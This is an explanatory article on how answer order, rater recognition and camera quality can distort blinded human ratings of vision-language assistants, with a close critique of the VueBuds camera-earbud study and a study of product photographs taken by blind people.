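# Blind side-by-side human ratings of vision-language assistants: controlling for answer order and camera quality

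## What a blinded side-by-side rating is and what can distort it

In a blinded side-by-side rating, a person called a rater reads two AI systems' answers to the same question, set next to each other, without knowing which system wrote which. The rater either scores both answers or picks the better one. Researchers use this method to compare assistants built on vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. People use such assistants on phones and smart glasses to ask what a menu says in English or how many calories a drink contains.

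### From the scene to the score

Take a tin of soup on a kitchen shelf. An experimenter points a pair of smart glasses at it and asks how much salt the soup contains. The camera in the glasses takes a picture, a vision-language model receives the picture along with the question, and the experimenter writes down the answer. Then the experimenter does the same with a rival device. The tin and the question now form one item: one image with one question, on which to compare the systems' answers. (Strictly it is one scene, if each device takes its own picture.)

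Some days later, a rater who has never been in that kitchen opens a web page showing a picture of the tin, the question and the two answers, and gives each answer a mark. Several things besides the quality of the answers may have affected those marks.

Camera quality is one thing that can distort the rating. If the glasses take sharp colour pictures and the rival takes small grey ones, the rival may misread the label even if its model is better at reading text. Anyone who then concludes that the rival has the worse model has mistaken a difference between cameras for a difference between models, which is called a camera confound.

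The picture shown to raters can also distort their ratings. If raters see each device's own image, they can tell the devices apart, and may mark an answer down because the picture beside it looks poor. Replacing those images with a reference photograph, taken of the same scene with a separate camera, avoids this. *VueBuds* (Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues, 2026) compared camera earbuds with smart glasses and used phone photographs in this way for most of its questions. The model still answers from its own device's image, so a reference photograph does not remove errors such as a misread label.

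Raters can sometimes identify a system even when its name is hidden. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave raters three texts under the neutral labels A, B and C, which is the minimum for blinding. A rater who uses one of the systems daily may still recognize its habits, such as bullet points or a stock opening phrase. For this reason, *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses models as judges, removes model-specific formatting and marks of style where possible. But layout and tone are part of what a user gets, so removing them leaves part of the answer unrated. Raters may also recognize answers they have seen before. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants put 62 questions to ten models themselves and later rated the answers with the model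 names concealed. Someone who remembered a phrase from the collecting stage could have known which model wrote it.

Last, one answer has to appear on the left or on top, which can lead to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first or on the left. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measures this bias in automatic evaluators with an order swap, showing the same pair in both orders. An evaluator without the bias should be right equally often in each order.

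### Why people do the rating

A computer can mark answers to "How many tins are on the shelf?" against a key, but most questions to an assistant are more open-ended. "What am I looking at?" has hundreds of good answers, and two of them may share hardly a word. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* that automatic measures based on word overlap with a reference answer can give a low score to a correct answer with unexpected wording. They add that studies have repeatedly found that these measures do not track human judgements. The paper calls human evaluation the gold standard for overall quality, while granting that automatic measures are cheap, quick and repeatable.

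A newer alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of papers used model judges before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. By then, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their model judges against people. The survey also found that model judges agree with people reasonably well on overall quality but much less on narrow criteria such as fluency.

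Model judges also have position bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small judge model that scored 75.8 on one benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6 in another. Stronger models show the bias too. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often chose the original in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6, which showed one of the clearest order effects, correctly described the flaw in 92% of the cases where it had chosen correctly in just one order. It was therefore able to find the flaw rather than guessing, but whether it did so depended partly on which proposal came first. Model judges are useful for rating large numbers of answers, but their ratings need to be checked against human ratings.

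### Scoring two answers, or choosing between them

A rater who sees two answers on the screen can either score each one on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5, or cast a preference vote for the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. The average of the scores is called the mean opinion score. This average may cover the raters of one answer or all raters and all items for one system. Janowski, Malfait and Pinson (2019) use separate names for these two averages in *Evaluating experiment design with unrepeated scenes for video quality subjective assessment*.

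Scores and votes each record something the other misses. Scores show how good the answers are. A rater who would score two answers 5 and 4 on one item, and 2 and 1 on another, casts the same vote both times, even though neither answer to the second item is useful. Votes can show a slight preference between two answers that the rater would both score 4. *Boosting Paired Comparison methodology in measuring visual discomfort of 3DTV* (Li, Barkowsky and Le Callet, 2013) makes roughly this case for votes, arguing that viewers find choosing easier than using a scale and that choosing picks up smaller differences.

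Showing two answers on one screen can also change the score each receives. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored translations from 0 to 100, with one to four on the screen at a time. With two on the screen, they took 55 seconds a passage instead of 78, but they were less consistent. When they scored the same translation again, their two scores differed by 14 points on average, compared with 10 when they saw translations singly. A stronger neighbour also lowered a translation's score by about half a point. That effect is tiny, and because neighbours were random, it affected every system alike. In a study of two systems, each answer always appears beside its rival, so the effect would probably make a real gap look a little wider than it is, though equally good systems should still tie.

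### A model of one score

Writing a score as a sum helps show which parts of it a study design can remove. Video-quality researchers already do this. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) traces the idea to a 2014 paper in which a single score is the clip's true quality, plus the viewer's personal bias, plus error. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) lets the size of the error vary from viewer to viewer, so that erratic viewers count for less.

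Clinical research supplies the term for order. In a crossover trial each patient takes both treatments, some in one order and some in the other, and *Steady state trials* writes the response as a general mean plus a treatment effect plus a period effect, the period being the patient's first or second stretch of treatment. Put position on the screen in place of period, and the two models join into one:

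score = system effect + position effect + item effect + rater effect + noise

The item effect accounts for some questions being easy for every system, and the rater effect accounts for some people being generous. If every rater scores both systems on the same items, these effects matter little to the comparison because they add the same amount to both sides. The parts are fixed only up to a constant. As Li, Bampis and colleagues note, raising every quality by a point and lowering every rater's bias by a point would not change the predicted scores. This does no harm because only the differences between systems are meaningful, and adding a point to every system leaves those the same.

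The position effect is different. In an invented study, system A has a true score of 3.2 and system B has 3.4, so B is better by 0.2. The answer on the left gets a bonus of 0.4. The study has one easy item, which adds 0.5 to every score, and one hard item, which subtracts 0.5. The example ignores rater effects and noise.

| Item | Answer on the left | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 4.1 | 3.9 |
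| Hard | A | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Easy | B | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Hard | B | 2.7 | 3.3 |

If A is always shown on the left, the data include only the top two rows. A averages 3.6 and B 3.4, so the worse system scores higher. The error can't be detected from those rows, and adding a thousand raters would only make people more confident in the wrong result. Counterbalancing means showing each system equally often in each position, ideally for every item, so the data include all four rows. A then averages 3.4 and B 3.6. Both averages are 0.2 too high because each system got the bonus half the time, but the gap between them is correct.

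Let *d* be A's true lead over B and *p* the advantage of appearing on the left. With A on the left the observed lead is *d* + *p*, and with B on the left it is *d* − *p*. The average of the two is *d* and half their difference is *p*, so rating each pair in both orders measures the bias as well as removing it. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) splits an automatic evaluator's scores this way and finds that the part due to order is on average 1.5 times as large as the part due to content.

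A bonus of 0.4 is large, and real raters may show much less. Zouhar and colleagues found hardly any difference in scores between positions on the screen. The calculation also depends on the left-hand position adding the same amount to both systems' scores, which may not be true. Suppose it adds 0.6 to A's score, because A's long answers tire people who reach them second, and only 0.2 to B's. Counterbalancing then leaves half the difference, 0.2, in A's favour, which turns B's real lead in the invented study into a tie. Crossover trials have a similar problem, called carryover. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* illustrates it with a drug that is still acting when the placebo period begins, which makes the placebo look effective, but only when the drug is given first.

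### Three levels of randomisation

"We randomised the order" can describe at least three procedures. In this example, the bonus is still 0.4, and 50 raters each rate all 20 items.

| Order drawn | Typical error in A's overall lead | Do more raters reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole study | 0.40 | No |
| Once for each item | 0.09 | No |
| Afresh for each rater and item | 0.01 | Yes |

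Drawing the answer order once for the whole study does not cancel the effect of position. Either system could have got the favored position, but whichever gets it keeps it on every item and for every rater. A single draw also weakens the blinding, because a rater can learn that the curt answers are always on the right.

Drawing the answer order at random for each item, and showing all raters that same order, removes most of the order bias from the overall average, because the bonus goes to A on some items and to B on others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes this kind of ordering, with ABC for one claim and CAB for another. The bonus usually doesn't cancel out completely, because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. About one time in four they split 13 to 7 or worse, which shifts the lead by at least 0.12. Adding raters doesn't reduce this error,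 since they all see the same 20 orders. Only adding items or deliberately splitting the orders evenly does. The results for single items stay as biased as before. In the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, A is on the left for the easy item and B is on the left for the hard one. B correctly leads by 0.2 overall, but A seems to win the easy question and B seems to win the hard one by 0.6. A researcher might well conclude, mistakenly, that B is especially good at hard questions.

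Drawing the order afresh for each rater and item means a thousand coin tosses instead of 20. About half the raters then see each order of each pair, which removes the bonus from the averages, including those for single items, though each individual score still contains it. An exact split, with 25 raters on each order of each item, works better than tossing coins and needs no extra ratings. Van der Lee and colleagues warn that full counterbalancing soon becomes demanding, because four answers have 24 possible orders, and say that random order will usually do. Two answers have only two orders, so full counterbalancing is practical here. In their main experiment, Li, Barkowsky and Le Callet shuffled the sequence of 105 pairs for each viewer and also balanced the order within pairs across viewers. Giving each viewer a separate random order is fairly new in video research. Janowski and colleagues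 recall that it arrived only when computers began to run the tests.

Readers often cannot tell which procedure a study used. Van der Lee and colleagues reviewed papers from two 2018 language technology conferences and found that only 12.5% reported details such as item order or randomisation method.

### Which device, or which model?

Shuffling the answers does not remove the camera confound, because each answer is generated from an image the camera has already captured. Whether the camera is a confound depends on the question. Someone deciding which glasses to buy wants to know which whole device gives better answers, so a poor camera should count against a device. For this comparison, each device should use its own camera and its own model, and raters should judge the answers against a reference photograph. If a label is legible in the photograph and one device could not read it, that device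 should get the lower score.

Someone choosing a model to build into a product wants to know which one answers better from the same image. Both models must therefore receive the same picture, and the raters should see it too. If the raters saw a crisp reference photograph instead, they would unfairly mark a model down for missing print that its input didn't show.

A comparison of devices does not show which model is better, and a tie is especially easy to misread. Suppose one device loses half a point to a bad camera and gains half a point from a good model, while its rival has an average camera and an average model. The devices tie even though one has a better model and the camera affects the ratings. To separate the effects of camera and model, an experimenter can cross them, giving each camera's image of every scene to each model. Two cameras and two models produce four answers per scene,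 which also show whether one model handles bad pictures better than the other. The usual obstacle is that a company selling a closed device may offer no way to give its model a photograph from another camera.

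## Camera earbuds against smart glasses: the VueBuds study

VueBuds are wireless earbuds with a small camera in each one, which Kim and colleagues built from ordinary Sony earbuds. The wearer looks at something, says "Hey Vue" and asks a question, and a vision-language model on a nearby computer answers through the earbuds. Kim and colleagues presented the work in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, where it received an honourable mention. In the study, 74 people compared the earbuds' answers with those of Ray-Ban Meta, Meta's camera glasses. The earbuds averaged 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the glasses averaged 3.32. Kim and colleagues' project page describes the earbuds' answers as "on par with Ray-Ban Meta".

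The researchers used a neutral photograph and a random answer order to keep the comparison fair. They also printed the whole questionnaire, with both answers to every question, so readers can check how well these controls worked.

### Where the answers came from

Each earbud takes a black-and-white picture of 324 by 239 pixels, less than a tenth of a megapixel, and sends it over Bluetooth to a computer. The computer runs Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, which writes the answer. The glasses send high-resolution pictures to a model in the cloud, according to a University of Washington (2026) news release. Because both the cameras and the models differ, the study compares complete devices rather than models alone.

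The researchers chose Qwen2.5-VL after testing five small models on 20 scenes captured with the earbuds. It had the highest overall accuracy, 80.1%, and was the quickest to start answering. Choosing a model to suit the earbuds' camera seems fair, since Meta presumably matches its model to its camera too. However, the description of the study doesn't give a version for the assistant in the glasses, and a company can update a cloud model at any time. The scores for the glasses therefore apply to Ray-Ban Meta as it was during the study, and nobody can now look up exactly which version that was.

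To collect the glasses' answers, the researchers pointed the glasses at a scene, asked the question aloud and typed out the spoken reply. For the earbuds, they captured the same scene with the earbud cameras and ran the pictures through Qwen, which answers in text. Some of the typed-out answers from the glasses contain what look like typing errors: the novelist Sally Rooney becomes "Salley", game controllers become "controlls", and the name on a bottle of soju, a Korean spirit, appears as a string of single letters. Someone wearing the glasses would not have heard the misspellings, but a rater reading them might think the system careless and take off a mark. The researchers could have avoided this by correcting the spelling.

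The wording of the earbuds' answers may also have put them at a disadvantage. Most of the answers read like captions and open with phrases such as "The image shows". In a separate test, 16 people wore the earbuds and asked questions in person, and nearly all the published sample answers from that test open with "I see" or "You're holding". The software gives the model standing instructions that vary with the type of picture, so those instructions may have differed between the two tests. If they did, the 74 raters judged answers that were stiffer than the ones wearers heard.

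### The raters and the questions

The raters were 48 men and 26 women aged 19 to 65. Most lived in the United States, and others lived in South Korea, Hong Kong and Japan. The researchers recruited them through personal networks and did not pay them. Each rater filled in a Google Form that began with questions about how often they wore glasses and earbuds. Kim and colleagues argued that earbuds could reach more people because 93.3% of respondents wore earbuds or headphones at least occasionally, compared with 62.7% for glasses.

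(These percentages don't fit 74 people. The share who wore glasses at least five days a week was 45.3%, which is 34 out of 75, and no whole number out of 74 comes to that. The reported chi-square statistic, 21.98, also comes out right for 75. One person more or less would hardly move an average score, but somebody seems to have answered the first part without being among the 74.)

Of the 17 items, four are requests to describe what is in view, four to read out text, three to translate, three to estimate calories, two to count objects and one to name a plant. Nearly everything in them is a household object at close range, and several objects appear more than once. The same novel is in questions 1 and 3, a granola bar is in 9 and 10, and a can of sparkling water is in 11 and 14. The items are therefore less varied than 17 unrelated scenes would be.

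The choice of tasks also suited the earbuds, because by the researchers' own account none required high resolution or identifying things by colour. The University of Washington notes that the earbuds can't answer questions about colour. The glasses would easily have won on a question such as "Which of these wires is red?", which people do ask. The team that built the earbuds wrote all the questions, and although they didn't necessarily choose them to favour their own device, that is a reason to treat the average rating as applying only to these tasks.

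Many raters probably couldn't check the three translations, because all three pictures show Korean packaging and most of the raters lived in the United States. For a packet of cream soup, the earbuds translated the text as "Creams" and the glasses wrongly called it a packet of instant noodles. Raters who couldn't read Korean had to go by how convincing each answer sounded, unless the packet also had some English on it. On these items, a fluent mistake could have scored as well as a correct translation.

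### The scale

Raters gave each answer its own score instead of choosing the better one. Kim and colleagues define the five points roughly as follows:

| Score | Label | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Wrong, hard to follow and no help |
| 2 | Fair | Partly to the point, with gaps |
| 3 | Good | Mostly right and of some help |
| 4 | Very good | Correct, easy to follow and of real use |
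| 5 | Excellent | The same qualities to a high degree |

The raters may not have seen the full definitions. The instructions on the printed form mention only "1 (Poor) to 5 (Excellent)". According to the Google Forms help page *Choose a type of question for your form*, a linear scale can have a label at each end, which leaves the middle points as bare numbers. The researchers could have put the definitions elsewhere in the form or used another type of question. But if raters saw only the two end labels, a 3 may have meant "middling" to them, and an average of 3.3 is then less positive than the definitions suggest. The comparison between the devices is unaffected, because raters used the same scale for both.

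Raters were also told on the form that the length of an answer should not affect its score. That was a lot to ask, because by the attribution explained below, the earbuds' answer is longer on all 17 questions, averaging 31 words to the glasses' 13. On question 12, which asks for a description of a tray of objects, the earbuds' answer has 68 words and the glasses' has 20. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a wearer would listen to the earbuds' answer for 27 seconds and the glasses' for 8, whereas a reader can skim the longer answer in a moment. Length is part of the quality of a spoken answer, and it isn't obvious that raters should have ignored it.

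Raters read the answers instead of hearing them from the devices, so their scores also don't reflect differences in voice or response time. The earbud prototype took about three seconds to begin answering.

### The phone photographs and the last two questions

For questions 1 to 15, the researchers showed raters a reference photograph taken with a mobile phone "to eliminate camera quality bias". Raters did not see the earbuds' small grey picture, but they could still see its effect on the answers.

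Questions 16 and 17 worked differently, but the paper describes them in two ways. In the main text, Kim and colleagues write that raters saw neutral images together with images captured by the earbuds, so that they could also judge the earbuds' picture quality. In the appendix questionnaire, raters read just before question 16 that they have been rating "two different AI wearable devices" and will now see the images from each device, because the scene differs slightly between the two. The appendix therefore has images from the glasses where the main text has neutral ones. Both accounts can be true only if the glasses' picture counts as the neutral one, or if raters saw three pictures.

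Either way, raters saw a picture from the earbuds, so these questions lacked the protection that phone photographs gave the first 15. The slight difference between the scenes also matters. Question 16 asks what kind of plant is shown, a fiddle-leaf fig. One answer names the plant. The other describes a small white dog sniffing a leafy potted plant and says the scene is in black and white, but never names the plant. The black-and-white remark suggests that this answer came from the earbuds' model, and presumably the dog walked into the earbuds' picture. If so, the two models were answering about different scenes, and one scene had a distraction. A low score is still fair because the earbuds' model didn't answer the question, but the item is not a clean comparison.

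The overall averages include these two questions. If the glasses led by a full point on both, which is a guess, the earbuds' lead on the other 15 questions would be about 0.14, compared with 0.01 overall. That is still small, but it differs from the result in the abstract, and an average for questions 1 to 15 alone would have been the better headline figure.

### The scores

Over all 17 questions the earbuds averaged 3.33 and the glasses 3.32, a gap that does not by itself prove the devices equally good. On most questions the two were typically within half a point of each other. The largest gaps in each direction were these:

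| Question | Earbuds | Glasses | Earbuds' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: translate a packet of cold noodles | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.3 |
| 15: count seven paintbrushes | 1.7 | 4.5 | −2.8 |
| All 17 | 3.33 | 3.32 | +0.01 |

Both answers to question 7 identified the packet's contents as a Korean cold noodle dish. The earbuds' answer quoted the Korean words and translated them, while the glasses' answer described the packet and mentioned that it listed ingredients. The form asked raters to imagine they had requested a translation, and they preferred the earbuds' answer, which looked like one.

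On question 15, the earbuds counted six brushes and the glasses counted seven, which was correct. Although the earbuds were off by only one, almost no raters preferred their answer. Kim and colleagues attribute the miscount to Qwen2.5-VL's limited numerical accuracy, but the earbuds' small grey image could also have hidden a brush.

Question 15 has a large effect on the total. An average lead of 0.01 over 17 questions means that the leads add up to about 0.17. Without question 15, they would add up to almost 3, and the earbuds would lead by an average of nearly 0.2 on the remaining 16. Two more questions with the same result as question 15 would have put the glasses ahead by an average of nearly 0.3. The near-perfect tie therefore depends on how many counting questions the researchers included. Someone who wants a device to translate menus or count stock would learn more from the results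 for individual questions, although there are too few of each kind to settle much.

The University of Washington reports that participants preferred the earbuds' translations and that the glasses did better at counting. The counting result is based on two questions, and neither device did well on one of them. The picture showed five screws, but the earbuds answered six and the glasses answered "several". The translation result is based on three packages in one language. For the soju bottle, the glasses at least got the name right, while the earbuds garbled it and described the contents as a type of rice wine.

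At the end of the form, raters could explain their scores in their own words. The researchers drew five criteria from these comments. Raters wanted accurate answers and were especially hard on counting errors. They also wanted answers that did what the question asked, such as providing a translation when they had asked for one. They liked answers that resembled everyday conversation, and they preferred direct answers to wordy ones and suitable expressions of uncertainty to confident mistakes. The paper does not report how many raters mentioned each criterion, so it is unclear how much each one mattered overall.

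Some of the criteria can favor different answers. Question 10 asks how many calories are in a granola bar. The earbuds answered that the nutrition label was not fully visible and gave no number, while the glasses gave 200 to 250, openly as a guess. A rater who cares most about honest uncertainty could prefer the first answer, and one who wants a usable answer would prefer the second. An average score combines these preferences.

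The preference for directness is awkward because the form had told raters to ignore length. A long answer can be direct, but one padded with a description of the sofa is both long and indirect, and it's hard to see how a rater could penalise only one of those faults. Any penalty for wordiness fell mainly on the earbuds, so the same earbuds and model might have scored higher with a better prompt.

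### Which answer came first

The only detail Kim and colleagues give about answer order is that they "randomized response order to prevent position bias". They may have drawn a new order for each rater, or drawn one order per question and used it for all 74 raters. The second method would leave the results for individual questions biased.

The printed questionnaire labels the two answers to each question Response A and Response B, without naming the devices. A figure in the main text identifies the answers to questions 7, 11 and 15, and Response A came from the earbuds in all three. For the other 14 questions, the wording suggests which device gave which answer. The answers known to come from the earbuds read like captions, while many of the others are short and conversational. The table shows these attributions, with asterisks marking the three confirmed questions. The word counts come from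 the printed answers.

| Question | Task and picture | Earbuds' answer | Words, earbuds | Words, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe: a novel in someone's hand | A | 36 | 10 |
| 2 | Describe: a tray of objects | B | 56 | 19 |
| 3 | Read: the same novel on a sofa | A | 41 | 7 |
| 4 | Translate: a bottle of soju | B | 32 | 6 |
| 5 | Read: another novel | A | 13 | 3 |
| 6 | Translate: a packet of cream soup | B | 21 | 10 |
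| 7 | Translate: a packet of cold noodles | A* | 31 | 20 |
| 8 | Count: five screws | B | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | Read: a granola bar | A | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | Calories: a granola bar | A | 49 | 17 |
| 11 | Calories: a can of sparkling water | A* | 26 | 10 |
| 12 | Describe: a tray of objects | B | 68 | 20 |
| 13 | Calories: a can of Spam | B | 44 | 29 |
| 14 | Read: a can of sparkling water | A | 9 | 4 |
| 15 | Count: seven paintbrushes | A* | 8 | 4 |
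| 16 | Name: a fiddle-leaf fig | B | 43 | 10 |
| 17 | Describe: a cluttered counter | A | 35 | 33 |

On this reading, the earbuds' answer is A on 10 questions and B on 7. If a coin were tossed for each of the 17 questions, the split would be at least this uneven about 63% of the time. The printed order is therefore consistent with a single random draw for each question. It is equally consistent with a fresh draw for every rater, if the authors printed only one version.

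The survey software makes a single draw somewhat more likely. Google's help page *Edit your form* describes settings that shuffle the order of the questions for each respondent, or the options within a multiple-choice, checkbox or drop-down question. Here people scored passages of text rather than picking from options, so neither setting obviously applies. The researchers could still have varied the order between respondents by sending out several versions of the form, or by laying out each pair of answers as rows of a grid and shuffling the rows.

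The printed form may also differ from the one raters saw. It offers age brackets such as 20 to 29, yet the paper gives the raters' mean age as 35.9, with a standard deviation to two decimal places. The form also writes a Korean word in Latin letters, while the main text uses Korean script. The authors evidently tidied the form for print or collected some details elsewhere. The claim that everyone saw the printed order is therefore an inference, as is the split of 10 to 7.

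Suppose, all the same, that everyone did see it, and that being Response A raises an answer's score by *d* compared with being Response B. The earbuds' lead is then too high by *d* on 10 questions and too low by *d* on 7. Averaged over all 17, the error is

(10*d* − 7*d*) / 17 = 3*d*/17,

or about 0.18*d*. On any single question the error is all of *d*. The next table removes the bonus from the reported results. A negative bonus means that B had the advantage.

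| Assumed bonus for A | Earbuds' lead overall | On question 7 | On question 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.01 | +1.3 | −2.8 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | +1.2 | −2.9 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.9 | −3.2 |
| −0.4 | +0.08 | +1.7 | −2.4 |

A bonus of 0.06 would erase the earbuds' overall lead, so the ratings don't justify ranking them first. But even a bonus of 0.4 would leave the two devices within a tenth of a point of each other, because most of the bonus cancels out. The averages would still be close if one attribution were wrong. The attribution for question 13 is the least certain because both answers mention an image. If the earbuds' answer there was A, the split would be 11 to 6 and the error would be 5*d*/17, or about 0.12 for a bonus of 0.4.

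Answer order doesn't explain the two largest gaps either. The earbuds' answer came first on both questions, but raters strongly preferred it on one and strongly disliked it on the other, and a consistent bonus for one position could not produce both results.

Answer order could explain the small gaps, though. If the reported difference on a question is 0.3, an order bonus of 0.3 could account for all of it, and a slightly larger bonus would mean that raters preferred the other device. Anyone using the chart of individual scores to decide, for example, which device reads text better would need to know how the researchers assigned the answer order. The researchers could settle this by publishing the scores along with the order each rater saw.

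### Could raters tell the systems apart?

Raters never saw device names next to the answers, but for most of the form they could probably tell which answers came from the same assistant. According to the table's attribution, 10 of the earbuds' 17 answers begin with "The image shows", and none of the glasses' do. Five of the glasses' answers begin with "I see", and none of the earbuds' do. The word "image" appears in 15 of the earbuds' answers and 2 of the glasses'. This evidence is partly circular, because the attribution relied in part on wording. But the three pairs identified in the paper follow the same pattern of length, and two of the three earbuds' answers contain the word "image". After five or six questions, an attentive rater could have noticed that one assistant kept describing an image while the other answered directly.

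Recognising an assistant's style can distort a rater's scores even if the rater doesn't know which device it belongs to. A rater who found the first few captions tiresome might mark down later ones in the same style, even when they were correct. Another might decide early on that the more detailed assistant was cleverer. Shuffling the order doesn't prevent this, because the style moves with the answer from A to B. Adding more questions doesn't help either, because it gives raters more chances to learn the pattern.

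To match each answer style to a device, the raters needed to know which devices were in the test. They had a good clue from the start, because the form's introduction mentioned that they would answer questions about earbuds and glasses and then rate answers from a visual AI system. The questions about their own earbuds and glasses came next. They were then asked to imagine wearing smart glasses, which may have misled some of them. A note before question 16 stated that two wearable devices were involved, and question 16 included both a picture from the earbuds and the answer that described its scene as black and white. Only two questions were left by then, so these later clues could not have affected scores on the first 15 unless raters went back and changed them.

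The clues matter more because the raters came from personal networks. Some may have known that a friend or relative was building earbuds with cameras, and people tend to judge a friend's work kindly. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this kind of bias through 450 interviews in Bangalore in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical.

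An online form with no interviewer puts much less pressure on raters. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 online participants what the study was meant to find. Those participants changed their beliefs about its purpose, but their behaviour, judgements and attitudes stayed the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the participants came from Prolific, a recruitment service, and had no obvious reason to care whether the researchers succeeded. The VueBuds raters also had no interviewer, but some presumably wished the researchers well. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) concludes that cues about what a study is meant to show often go uncontrolled in research involving computers.

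Two small changes to the form would have helped. The questions about earbuds and glasses could have come at the end, so that raters didn't get a clue about the devices being tested before they scored the answers. A final question could have asked raters to guess which device had given a few of the answers. If their guesses were no better than chance, the blinding would have worked. If they were much better, the researchers could have checked whether the good guessers gave the earbuds higher scores than other raters did.

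Without such a check, neither the size nor the overall direction of any favouritism is known. Friends of the team who recognised the earbuds' answers would probably have rated them generously, while raters who grew tired of the captions would have rated them harshly. Extreme generosity seems unlikely, because the friends and acquaintances who served as raters gave the earbuds' answer to question 15 an average of 1.7 when it miscounted the paintbrushes by only one.

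## How much the camera changes the answer

A poor camera can change an assistant's score in two ways. Raters who see the poor picture may judge the answer differently, and a model that receives it may give a worse answer. For most of the VueBuds questions, Kim and colleagues showed raters phone photographs, which removed the first effect but not the second.

The first route doesn't always hurt the device with the worse camera. Suppose two of the seven paintbrushes in question 15 had merged into one in the earbuds' picture. A rater looking at that picture would have counted six, agreed with the earbuds' answer and given it a high score. With the phone photograph, raters could see that the answer was wrong. An experimenter could measure this route on its own by keeping the answers fixed and showing half the raters the phone photograph and the other half the device's image. The VueBuds study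 didn't test this. The second route is easier to measure because it requires only models and a way to check their answers.

### Product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people

A blind person can photograph a tin and ask an app what it is, but can't easily check whether the picture is sharp or includes the label. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, measured how much flaws in such pictures affect the answers. They started from 23,431 photographs in VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind people, and selected 1,859 that each showed one packaged product. Of these, 729 had no flaws and 1,130 had at least one, usually blur, bad framing or rotation. Most of the flaw labels came from *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, a 2020 dataset paper for which five crowdworkers looked at each picture.

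Four researchers recorded the product, brand and variety in every picture (for example, kidney beans, Great Value, light red). Four models then captioned each picture from the same prompt, and the researchers checked all 7,436 captions against those records. A caption counted as correct only if it got all three right. The team set this standard after surveying 86 blind and low-vision people, who reported that captions often left out critical details.

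To blind the checking, the researchers labelled the models A to D, hid the list of flaws and shuffled the pictures. Checkers used the written records in place of a reference photograph. If they knew that a tin contained kidney beans, they didn't have to judge the caption from a blurred picture. The table gives the percentage of correct captions.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
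|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| All three flaws | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

Even the best model lost 24 percentage points, and Molmo lost 51. The mistakes could be serious. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a blurred tin of kidney beans, but Gemini described it as sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili. Those three answers would still be wrong if raters saw a sharp photograph of the tin.

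The flaws also changed how the models compared with each other. Llama and Molmo were practically level on clean photographs, but Llama led by 8 points on flawed ones. On photographs that were only rotated it led by 36 points, though there were just 55 of them. Someone who compared the two models on crisp, upright pictures would have called it a tie. (Software can turn a picture upright before the model receives it, so this particular weakness may not matter in a well-made app.)

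Which model holds up better depends partly on the measure. Llama lost 42 percentage points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 lost 24, so Llama seems more fragile by that measure. GPT-4.1's error rate rose more, about 17-fold compared with 4-fold for Llama, because it made so few mistakes on clean photographs. Using a regression, Garg and colleagues found that blur cut the odds of a correct caption, the ratio of right to wrong captions, by 88%. For GPT-4.1, that means accuracy fell from about 97% to 82%. Users care how many more answers will be wrong, so percentage points are probably the best guide for them.

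The clean and flawed photographs mostly show different products, so some of the drop could come from harder products rather than worse pictures. One near-matched pair suggests that picture quality matters a great deal. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways photograph of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the "M" out of frame. Three of the four got it right in another blurred, sideways photograph that showed the whole "M". The selection also left out the worst pictures, because it included only those that at least three of five crowdworkers found clear enough to describe. The drop across all the photographs blind people take would presumably be larger.

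Many of these flaws come from poor aim rather than the camera itself, but smart glasses are prone to the same ones. *From faces to HDR scenes* (2026) explains that wearers have no preview and can frame a picture only by turning their heads. Manufacturers compensate with wide-angle lenses, which make each object smaller in the picture.

### The same scenes at two resolutions

Kim and colleagues chose the earbuds' model with a test that avoids the problem of different products. They gave five models the same 20 scenes from the earbuds' cameras at two resolutions, about 160 and 320 pixels wide. The larger pictures have four times as many pixels.

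Every model was more accurate at the higher resolution. The relative gain was 35% for Qwen2.5-VL and Moondream, 61% for MiniCPM-V and 96% for LLaVA. Qwen2.5-VL reached 80.1%, so it must have started at about 59%, a rise of 21 percentage points.
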